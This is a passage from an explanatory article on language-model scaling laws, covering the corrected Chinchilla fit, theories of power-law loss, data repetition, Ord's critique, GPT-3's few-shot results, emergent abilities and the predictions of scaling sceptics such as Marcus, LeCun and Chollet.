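A hundredfold increase in compute has lowered the loss by about 6% and halved the part of the loss above the floor, from 0.246 to 0.124. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so in that formula enough compute can always halve the loss again. If the floor is 1.69, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's loss, but each increase of about 90 times in compute halves the part above the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half as large as it should be.

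The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a graph in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the paper's other two methods gave about 20, which is also roughly what Chinchilla used. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. Justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error.

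The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and its best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, published formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
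| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two formulas give nearly the same loss for Gopher but different losses for the model that DeepMind never trained. The published formula gives that model a loss of 1.81, which is below 1.82, the lowest loss the corrected formula allows. Two curves can fit the same points well and still imply different amounts of remaining improvement.

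The form of the equation is also open to question. Barkeshli and colleagues say it has little theoretical support and often fits the data much worse than other methods. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which model size and amount of data interact. On one large collection of training runs, this formula's errors were about a third of Chinchilla's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the effect of more data. Its most distant predictions were hardly better than Chinchilla's.

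### Why the error might follow a power law

If researchers knew why loss follows a power law, they would have a better idea of how long the trend will continue and whether the exponent can be improved. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as still unclear, but there are several theories.

One starts from the shape of the data. A photograph of a face may contain a million dots, but faces vary in far fewer than a million ways: the angle, the light, the expression and so on. Such photographs lie close to a surface with few dimensions inside a space with very many. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan linked the exponent to the number of dimensions in 2020, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed the idea. Suppose the surface has d dimensions, and a network with N parameters divides it into about N patches. Each patch is then about N^(−1/d) wide. When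 a network copies a smooth curve with straight pieces, its error shrinks with the square of their width, and the extra loss shrinks with the square of that error. The loss above the floor should therefore fall as

N^(−4/d).

This would explain why different tasks have different exponents and why a better network doesn't change them. But predicting an exponent requires knowing the dimension d, which is hard to measure for text. Calculating d from the exponents instead gives about 53 for Kaplan's 0.076 and about 12 for Chinchilla's 0.34.

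In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful. Common skills, such as ending a sentence with a full stop, matter for many tokens, while rare ones, such as completing a chess opening, matter for very few. If the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+a)), a model that has learned the first n skills has an avoidable loss proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this loss falls with the total number of parameters N as N^(−a). If learning each skill also takes a fixed number of examples, the loss falls more slowly with the amount of data D, as D^(−a/(1+a)).

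The theory explains how a smooth average could hide many sudden improvements in single skills. It also predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for size. In the published Chinchilla fit, the exponent for size is 0.34, so the exponent for data should be 0.25, which is fairly close to the published 0.28. In the corrected fit, however, the exponent for data is 0.37, while the theory predicts 0.26. Nobody has a full list of the skills or their frequencies, so the theory can't yet predict the exponents from the text itself.

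The theory of skills and several others assume that the data already contain a power law, as language does in the frequencies of its words. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this assumption is necessary. They made a network of 8,192 points, joined about 53,000 pairs of points at random, and recorded long random walks through it. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point in a walk. Every point has roughly the same number of links, so nothing in these data follows a power law. The loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted the results much worse.

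So the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. A power law in the data may still be the reason for the one seen in language, where the exponents are much smaller. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. They have no formula that predicts either exponent.

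*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives a scaling law for the case where data is the limit, using two measured properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty above the floor is proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens, the link is proportional to n^(−δ).

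A model can use a link between distant tokens only if it has seen enough text to tell the link from chance. With D tokens of text, chance produces apparent links with a strength of about D^(−1/2), so the model can use tokens up to a distance of

n = D^(1/(2δ)).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is

n^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2δ)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and δ was 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of transformers that the team trained on the same texts. No earlier theory had predicted an exponent for real language without adjusting any constants to fit.

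The test covered only small models, which could use a few tens of tokens of context. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time, and Cagnetta and colleagues say they don't know whether the formula still holds for them. They also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, so their prediction doesn't come purely from counting words. A different kind of network might learn links between distant tokens with less data and have a larger exponent.

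In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of a language model's loss to the limited width of its layers. The model has to represent many more features of text than its layers have room for, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Liu calculates that this adds a loss proportional to 1/width. A transformer's number of parameters, N, grows with its depth times the square of its width. If developers increase depth and width together, width grows as N^(1/3), and this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to the exponents of 0.34 and 0.35 in the Chinchilla fits. The match is some evidence for this explanation, but other theories can account for the same exponent.

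### Limits of the curves

A scaling law is an empirical pattern, and it could fail outside the range where people have checked it. Raffel (2026) notes in *When will language models be good enough?* that in about 1965, after aircraft had been getting faster and larger for many years, some people thought commercial space travel was close. Passenger aircraft today are no faster than they were then.

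In the Chinchilla results, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line of best results curves slightly, so a projection from the smallest models differs from a projection from the largest. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their results, but wrote that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. Hestness and colleagues expected a floor in every real task, though they had reached one only in toy problems.

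The floor limits how accurately a model can predict text, but not necessarily how useful the model can be. A model near the floor would be extremely capable, because some text is very hard to predict without knowing a lot. For example, to predict the last line of a calculation, a model has to do the calculation or know the answer.

The formulas also assume that a model sees each piece of text only once. When good text is scarce, developers go over it several times, and in 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. After that, the benefit shrinks. In their formula, U tokens of text with R extra passes are worth

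U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

tokens of new text, where R* is a constant fitted to the results. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text, and 40 passes would be worth about 15 times. Even endless repetition could never be worth more than 16 times.

That formula is too optimistic, because repetition can also do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models with up to 16 passes over the data. Eventually the loss on new text began to rise, because the models were memorising their training text. The damage grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller collections of text. In its simplest form, their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula,

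P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant.

With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model would have 700 million parameters and train for ten passes over the data according to the Chinchilla formula, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes according to their law. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower. Training with a strong penalty on large parameters, which discourages memorising, also reduced the harm from repeating data by about 70%.

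Repetition can also mislead people who use small experiments to plan large ones. A small test may go through a collection of mathematics once, while the full training run goes through it 20 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that the two runs are then not comparable, even though they use the same mixture of texts.

The effect of repeating training data varies between tasks. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), networks that classified sprays of particles from collisions needed about ten times more compute to reach a given loss when they reused data. In contrast, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a few hundred worked examples of reasoning could teach a model more than a single pass over a larger set. But this was a short final stage of training, for a model that had already learned from a huge amount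 of text.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have read the scaling laws too favourably. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the lines in the graphs look straight because the axes are logarithmic. In Kaplan's graph for compute, the loss falls by only about half an order of magnitude while compute grows by many orders of magnitude. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, then compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem manageable if the compute it needs grows faster than the third power. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step, but compute still has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy.

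Ord calls the scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies had already halved the error once by using a million times more compute. He added that they would need another millionfold increase to halve it again, and that scaling would "probably" be over after that.

Ord's arithmetic is right for Kaplan's formula, but total loss understates progress because much of it is unavoidable. Halving only the avoidable part takes about 90 times more compute with the published Chinchilla constants and about 50 times more with the corrected ones, which is still a large increase. Ord also notes that Chinchilla's curve bends away from a straight line, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. However, an unavoidable minimum loss would produce that kind of bend for any learning method, however efficient.

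A small drop in average loss can reflect a large improvement in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. A user would see the model go from getting almost every calculation wrong to getting most of them right, while the graph of average loss would barely change.

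Chinchilla's loss, for example, was only 0.03 to 0.06 below Gopher's by the formulas, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On another collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

One weakness of this reply is that a model can also lower its loss by learning things that few people care about, such as the usual layout of a forum post. The average loss doesn't distinguish these improvements from improvements in arithmetic, so we can't tell from a scaling law alone whether the next drop in loss will be useful. The demonstrated abilities of larger models are separate evidence, and GPT-3 provided the first dramatic example.

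Ord accepts that practical benefits may grow much faster than accuracy does. He thinks this is why the heads of AI companies were impressed, because they saw that they could afford thousands of times more compute and that the prize might be most of the world's labour. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a reader pointed to graphs from OpenAI in which compute and revenue had both roughly tripled every year. If revenue grows as fast as compute, the slow fall in loss hardly matters. Ord replied that higher revenue may be paying for more compute, rather than more compute producing the revenue. He doubted that ten times more compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times more revenue.

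*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) gives another reason why progress has continued. The compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, and its real cost depends on how efficiently companies can do it. When chips and software improve, the same money buys more of that work. The returns to compute still diminish, but companies reach each new point on the curve for less money than it would have taken a few years before.

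Spending can't grow tenfold every few years forever, and Ord expects scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He also thinks progress could instead speed up unexpectedly if someone finds a method that needs as little text as people do, since companies could run it on data centres built for today's inefficient methods.

### Better data or better models

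The constants in a scaling law hold for one kind of network and one body of text. Improving either lets the same compute reach a lower prediction error. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress has made compute about three times as productive every year. That estimate combines both kinds of improvement, and researchers have begun to separate them.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for much of the gain. For example, it compares Meta's Llama 2 with the later Chinese model Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and questions written for training. Llama 2 probably contains more knowledge of obscure forum posts, but few users need it.

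Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They collected language model designs published between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and public collections of text from the same years. They then trained small models with every combination of design and text. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. They measured each improvement by how much less compute the newer design or text needed to reach the same score.

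At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made compute 12.0 times as productive, and six years of better models made it 3.7 times as productive. The oldest dataset held only about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest came from a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text that helps models most.

The two gains multiplied together would be 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the oldest design and text directly with the newest, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The two kinds of improvement may therefore overlap, and the gain is much less than Epoch AI's threefold a year. Measurement noise may explain some of the gap, since a few of the scores varied widely between runs.

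The experiment was also very small. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times more compute than the largest of these models. Poor text harms small models more because they have little capacity, while a large model can absorb a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Patel and Han add that many design changes were meant to make larger training runs possible, for example by stopping the numbers in the network from growing out of control. A test on small models shows almost none of the benefit of such changes. The questions were mostly multiple choice and based on ordinary English prose, so a test of programming might have given a different split.

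Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reaches a similar view from other evidence. It suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, and that a few design changes that matter mainly at large scale may account for much of the rest. If so, past rates of progress are a less certain guide to future progress in pretraining. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive, and developers can only filter a fixed archive so many times. Text written by AI models may extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it.

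## GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

A company can use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, but customers want to know what the model can do. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could add numbers, unscramble words and translate sentences, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. It did more than any earlier system to make people take the scaling hypothesis seriously.

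GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, so most of the difference between the two models came from size and data.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested a method that needs only a few examples and no further training. The researchers put solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and added an unsolved one at the end. If the prompt lists scrambled words with their solutions and ends with "skicts =", the most likely next word is "sticks". The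 model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns about the task comes from the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot if the prompt has an instruction but no examples.

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes and gave them all the same tests. With 50 examples in the prompt, five of them got the following shares of addition problems exactly right:

| Parameters | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit | Four-digit | Five-digit |
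|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

The last row would have been hard to predict from the first three. The largest model also made much better use of the examples. On three-digit addition it scored 34% with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with 50, while the model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed below 1% however many it received.

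Two findings suggest that the model had not simply memorised the sums from the web. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model's wrong answers also often contained calculation errors, such as not carrying a one.

GPT-3's other results were uneven. It scored 71.2% on a set of trivia questions, slightly better than the best system trained for that test. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8, while the best trained system scored 89.0. It could spell almost no words backwards (0.44%), and it did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

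### The bitter lesson

A year earlier, the computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that results like this fit a pattern from 70 years of AI research, in which general methods that can use more and more computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler program that uses far more of it does better.

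Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

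Sutton's examples are real, but he picked them with hindsight, and in each one people can easily tell whether the program succeeded. They also don't show which general method will work next. Sutton's two candidates were search and learning, and GPT-3 did little search. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which learn mainly by imitating people. So the bitter lesson supports using more computation, but it doesn't show that a bigger GPT will be enough.

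### Why predicting text might require understanding

The fullest early argument that it might be enough came from the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written shortly after GPT-3's release. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people write depends on facts, logic, physical causes and other people's motives.
2. A model in training first learns the cheap regularities, such as which letters are common, because they lower the loss fastest.
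3. Once it has learned those, the errors that remain are increasingly ones that only knowledge or reasoning can remove.
4. If the loss keeps falling, the model must therefore at some point acquire knowledge and reasoning.
5. The scaling laws indicate that the loss will keep falling as models grow.

Branwen measures this process in bits per character, the loss per character with logarithms to base 2. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell and punctuate brings it to between 3 and 4. Knowing which words tend to occur together takes it below 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they can pass for human writing for a few lines. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7.

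The more interesting abilities improve a language model's predictions only slightly. Always predicting the right pronoun for Janelle, instead of choosing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Making predictions consistent with a character's death ten sentences earlier lowers it by less than 0.0001 bits per character. A model that fully matched human performance would have to get all such things right.

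Networks could also lower the loss by memorising, but Branwen argues that this works only for a while. A network may be able to store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, so it memorises first. But the web contains far more arithmetic than any network can store, and with enough data, learning to add becomes the most compact way to predict it.

There is some direct evidence that models learn the process behind their data. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello has simple rules and complete records, so this result shows that learning to predict can produce a representation of the world, but not that it will do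 so for medicine or law.

Branwen also listed ways the argument could fail. There might not be enough text for a model to learn rare and subtle patterns despite the noise. The necessary models might be impossibly large. A network might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason, or might need a different design to do so. For these reasons, Branwen had long found the argument unconvincing, though logically sound, and he changed his mind because GPT-3 worked.

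Branwen's essay overstates how much the loss fell. It says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was roughly a quarter. If anything, this helps the argument, since it means GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

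A harder problem is that a model can beat people's average performance at prediction without matching their abilities. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people compete with language models at guessing the next token of ordinary web text, and even small versions of GPT-3 won. Those models could not do most writing jobs. They won because they were very good at predicting the many tokens that depend on habits of wording, though people were better at the few that depend on following an argument. Branwen's argument strictly requires a model to match people on every text, and the average loss does not show how close a model is to that.

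### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

People use the terms "weak" and "strong" scaling hypothesis in two ways. For Branwen and CeSIA, the strong hypothesis is that present kinds of network need only more scale, and the weak one is that researchers still have important parts to invent. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) instead defines the weak hypothesis as the claim that loss falls as a power law as compute grows, and the strong one as the claim that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

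Critics say that the weak hypothesis is easy to test by checking whether the loss follows the curve, but that nobody would care about it if loss had no connection with ability. They argue that the strong hypothesis is the one that matters, but that no observation could refute it as it stands because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what model size. Supporters can count any ability that appears as a success, and can say the model was too small if an ability doesn't appear.

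After GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, OpenAI suggested that a model which reads only from left to right might be the wrong kind for the task. Two years later Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, did better than chance after training with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Scale solved the problem, and people who had blamed the design were wrong. But nobody had predicted that eight times as much compute would be enough, and if PaLM had failed too, supporters of the scaling hypothesis could have said that models needed even more.

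Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers know what they are measuring. A person who does well on one part of an intelligence test tends to do well on the others, which is why psychologists think the parts measure something in common. Nobody has established the same for language models, so a model with an "IQ of 150" may just be good at IQ tests. This is a serious problem for measuring a model's general intelligence, but it matters less to a firm that wants a program fixed, because the firm can give the model the program and see whether it fixes it.

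The objection to the strong hypothesis applies to the way people often use it, but they can answer it by naming a task and a level of compute in advance. Whether anyone can do this successfully depends on how abilities change as models grow.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of abilities that looked unpredictable. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically the score stays near chance over a large range of compute and then climbs steeply. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit arithmetic began to work at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained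 with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

Some techniques also work only in models above a certain size, so a researcher who tried them on small models would have given them up. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made those with about 100 billion better.

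A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic problems, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

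Suppose that three models of increasing size get each digit of an answer right with probability 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97, and that the answer has ten digits. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The score for whole answers jumps from almost zero to about three-quarters. The loss per digit goes from 0.36 to 0.11 to 0.03, falling by a factor of roughly 3.4 each time. If compute also grew by a constant factor from each model to the next, this would be an ordinary power law. A smooth scaling law can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

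But harsh scoring doesn't fully explain GPT-3's arithmetic results. The largest model got 80.4% of three-digit sums right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, it got each digit right about 93% of the time. At that rate it should have solved about 70% of five-digit sums, but it solved only 9.3%. Its accuracy on each digit was evidently lower in longer sums, so the small models' failure on long sums wasn't only an effect of scoring. The rise also looks more abrupt in the table because OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

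Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. They confirmed on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss on the right answer improves even while the score stays near chance. But many emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice questions are also marked all or nothing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this reply by scoring MMLU with the probability the model gave the correct choice, which can change gradually. The score still stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then rose.

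Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained many times on the same addition task from different random starting points. Even when scored on a continuous scale, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. A developer who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump just because the larger model happened to land in the better cluster.

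*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives an example of smooth and sudden change happening together. Researchers asked models of increasing size who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest didn't seem to understand the question, larger ones answered "George Washington" both times, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased.

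For someone who needs a correct sum, the jump is real whatever causes it, because an answer with nine of its ten digits right is useless. But the mirage argument changes how far in advance people can predict a new ability. If progress is smooth under a score that gives partial credit, a developer can track that score in small models and estimate when the score for fully correct answers will rise. This would also answer the philosophers' objection, because the hypothesis would then make predictions that could fail.

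### Predicting scores in advance

OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, each with tests that a program must pass. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its pass rate, based on models that used no more than a thousandth of its compute. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k),

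where C is compute and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm does the same job as in the ten-digit example: it turns a score that shoots up into a quantity that falls steadily.

The forecast was accurate, and it is some of the best evidence that useful ability improves predictably as loss falls. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models almost never solve, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. A new ability would show on those problems. GPT-4 also did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, which involved judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

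Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute may not work in general. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports forecasts of the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an openly available model, from smaller models in the same family. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models used at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, and became unreliable below that.

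A formula can be right about the effect of scale with a fixed method and still underestimate progress, because methods improve. One example is an estimate by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the pass rate on programming problems from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. But the record was already higher than that, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

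In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a curve, or showed no trend.

Small changes in an experiment could greatly affect its results. On the same set of common-sense questions, one team found that scores rose and fell irregularly, while another found that they followed a smooth curve. Both teams used some of the same training text, but the second offered more answer choices, among other differences. Measuring the loss on web pages instead of computer code could also change which of two training datasets looked better.

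The 39% probably understates how predictable abilities are in leading models. The largest model in the earlier study had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and a task too hard for every model tested will show no trend. Lourie and colleagues also found that one reading test seemed to have no trend in one set of models only because the models' losses were too similar. Averages over many tasks are steadier than results on single tasks, and the earlier study predicted its averages well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the network's design changes.

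Falling loss is therefore good evidence that the next model will be better overall, but weak evidence that it will be able to do a particular job. Evidence of overall improvement may be enough for an investor in an AI company, but a hospital that wants to know whether next year's model can read scans will usually have to wait and test it.

### What the sceptics predicted

Supporters of scaling have made some poor predictions. Branwen thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an "arms race", but within three years most large technology companies were in one. Four well-known criticisms of scaling included predictions specific enough to check.

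Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. They imagine a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on desert islands, learns the patterns of their messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

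Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the problem "three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By the time their paper appeared in July 2020, GPT-3 was already adding two-digit numbers without a mistake. Today's models also give sensible advice about bears. If such models don't understand what they write, as Bender and Koller can still maintain, then understanding in their sense isn't necessary for sums or useful advice. Many newer models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so the original argument doesn't cover them.

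The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that scaling laws were only observations and might not last, and that reliable AI would need explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. That December he predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes, state falsehoods fluently, and be too unreliable to connect to other programs. GPT-4 did make foolish mistakes and state falsehoods, as models in late 2026 still sometimes do. His prediction about connecting to other programs no longer holds for newer models, which now operate software for hours at a time.

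Deep learning did not stall in 2022, but Marcus can fairly claim to have anticipated part of what followed. Leading systems now run code and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools of the sort he recommended, although the networks learn to use them rather than having the rules built in. In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to explain what is happening in a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems can now do the last of these, even for very long proofs.

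Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun thought that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year, apparently because enough of everyday physics is implicit in what people write.

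LeCun's other argument uses the same arithmetic as the ten-digit example. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

This calculation assumes that a model can't correct its errors. If so, a model with an error rate of 1% per token has about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 tokens without a mistake, and long pieces of work should be hopeless. If it corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate is 0.01% and the chance of success is about 90%. Models trained to reason before they answer do correct their errors, and they now complete work that takes many thousands of tokens. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data. Success with text doesn't refute his view that robots will need something of this kind.

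François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the criticism that was easiest to test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task shows little about a system's intelligence if the system has had unlimited practice, and that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently the system learns something new. He designed a test called ARC, later ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet expected that larger language models would not solve them, because each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised patterns help little.

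For five years Chollet was right. GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute on the puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, but the test puzzles were new. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

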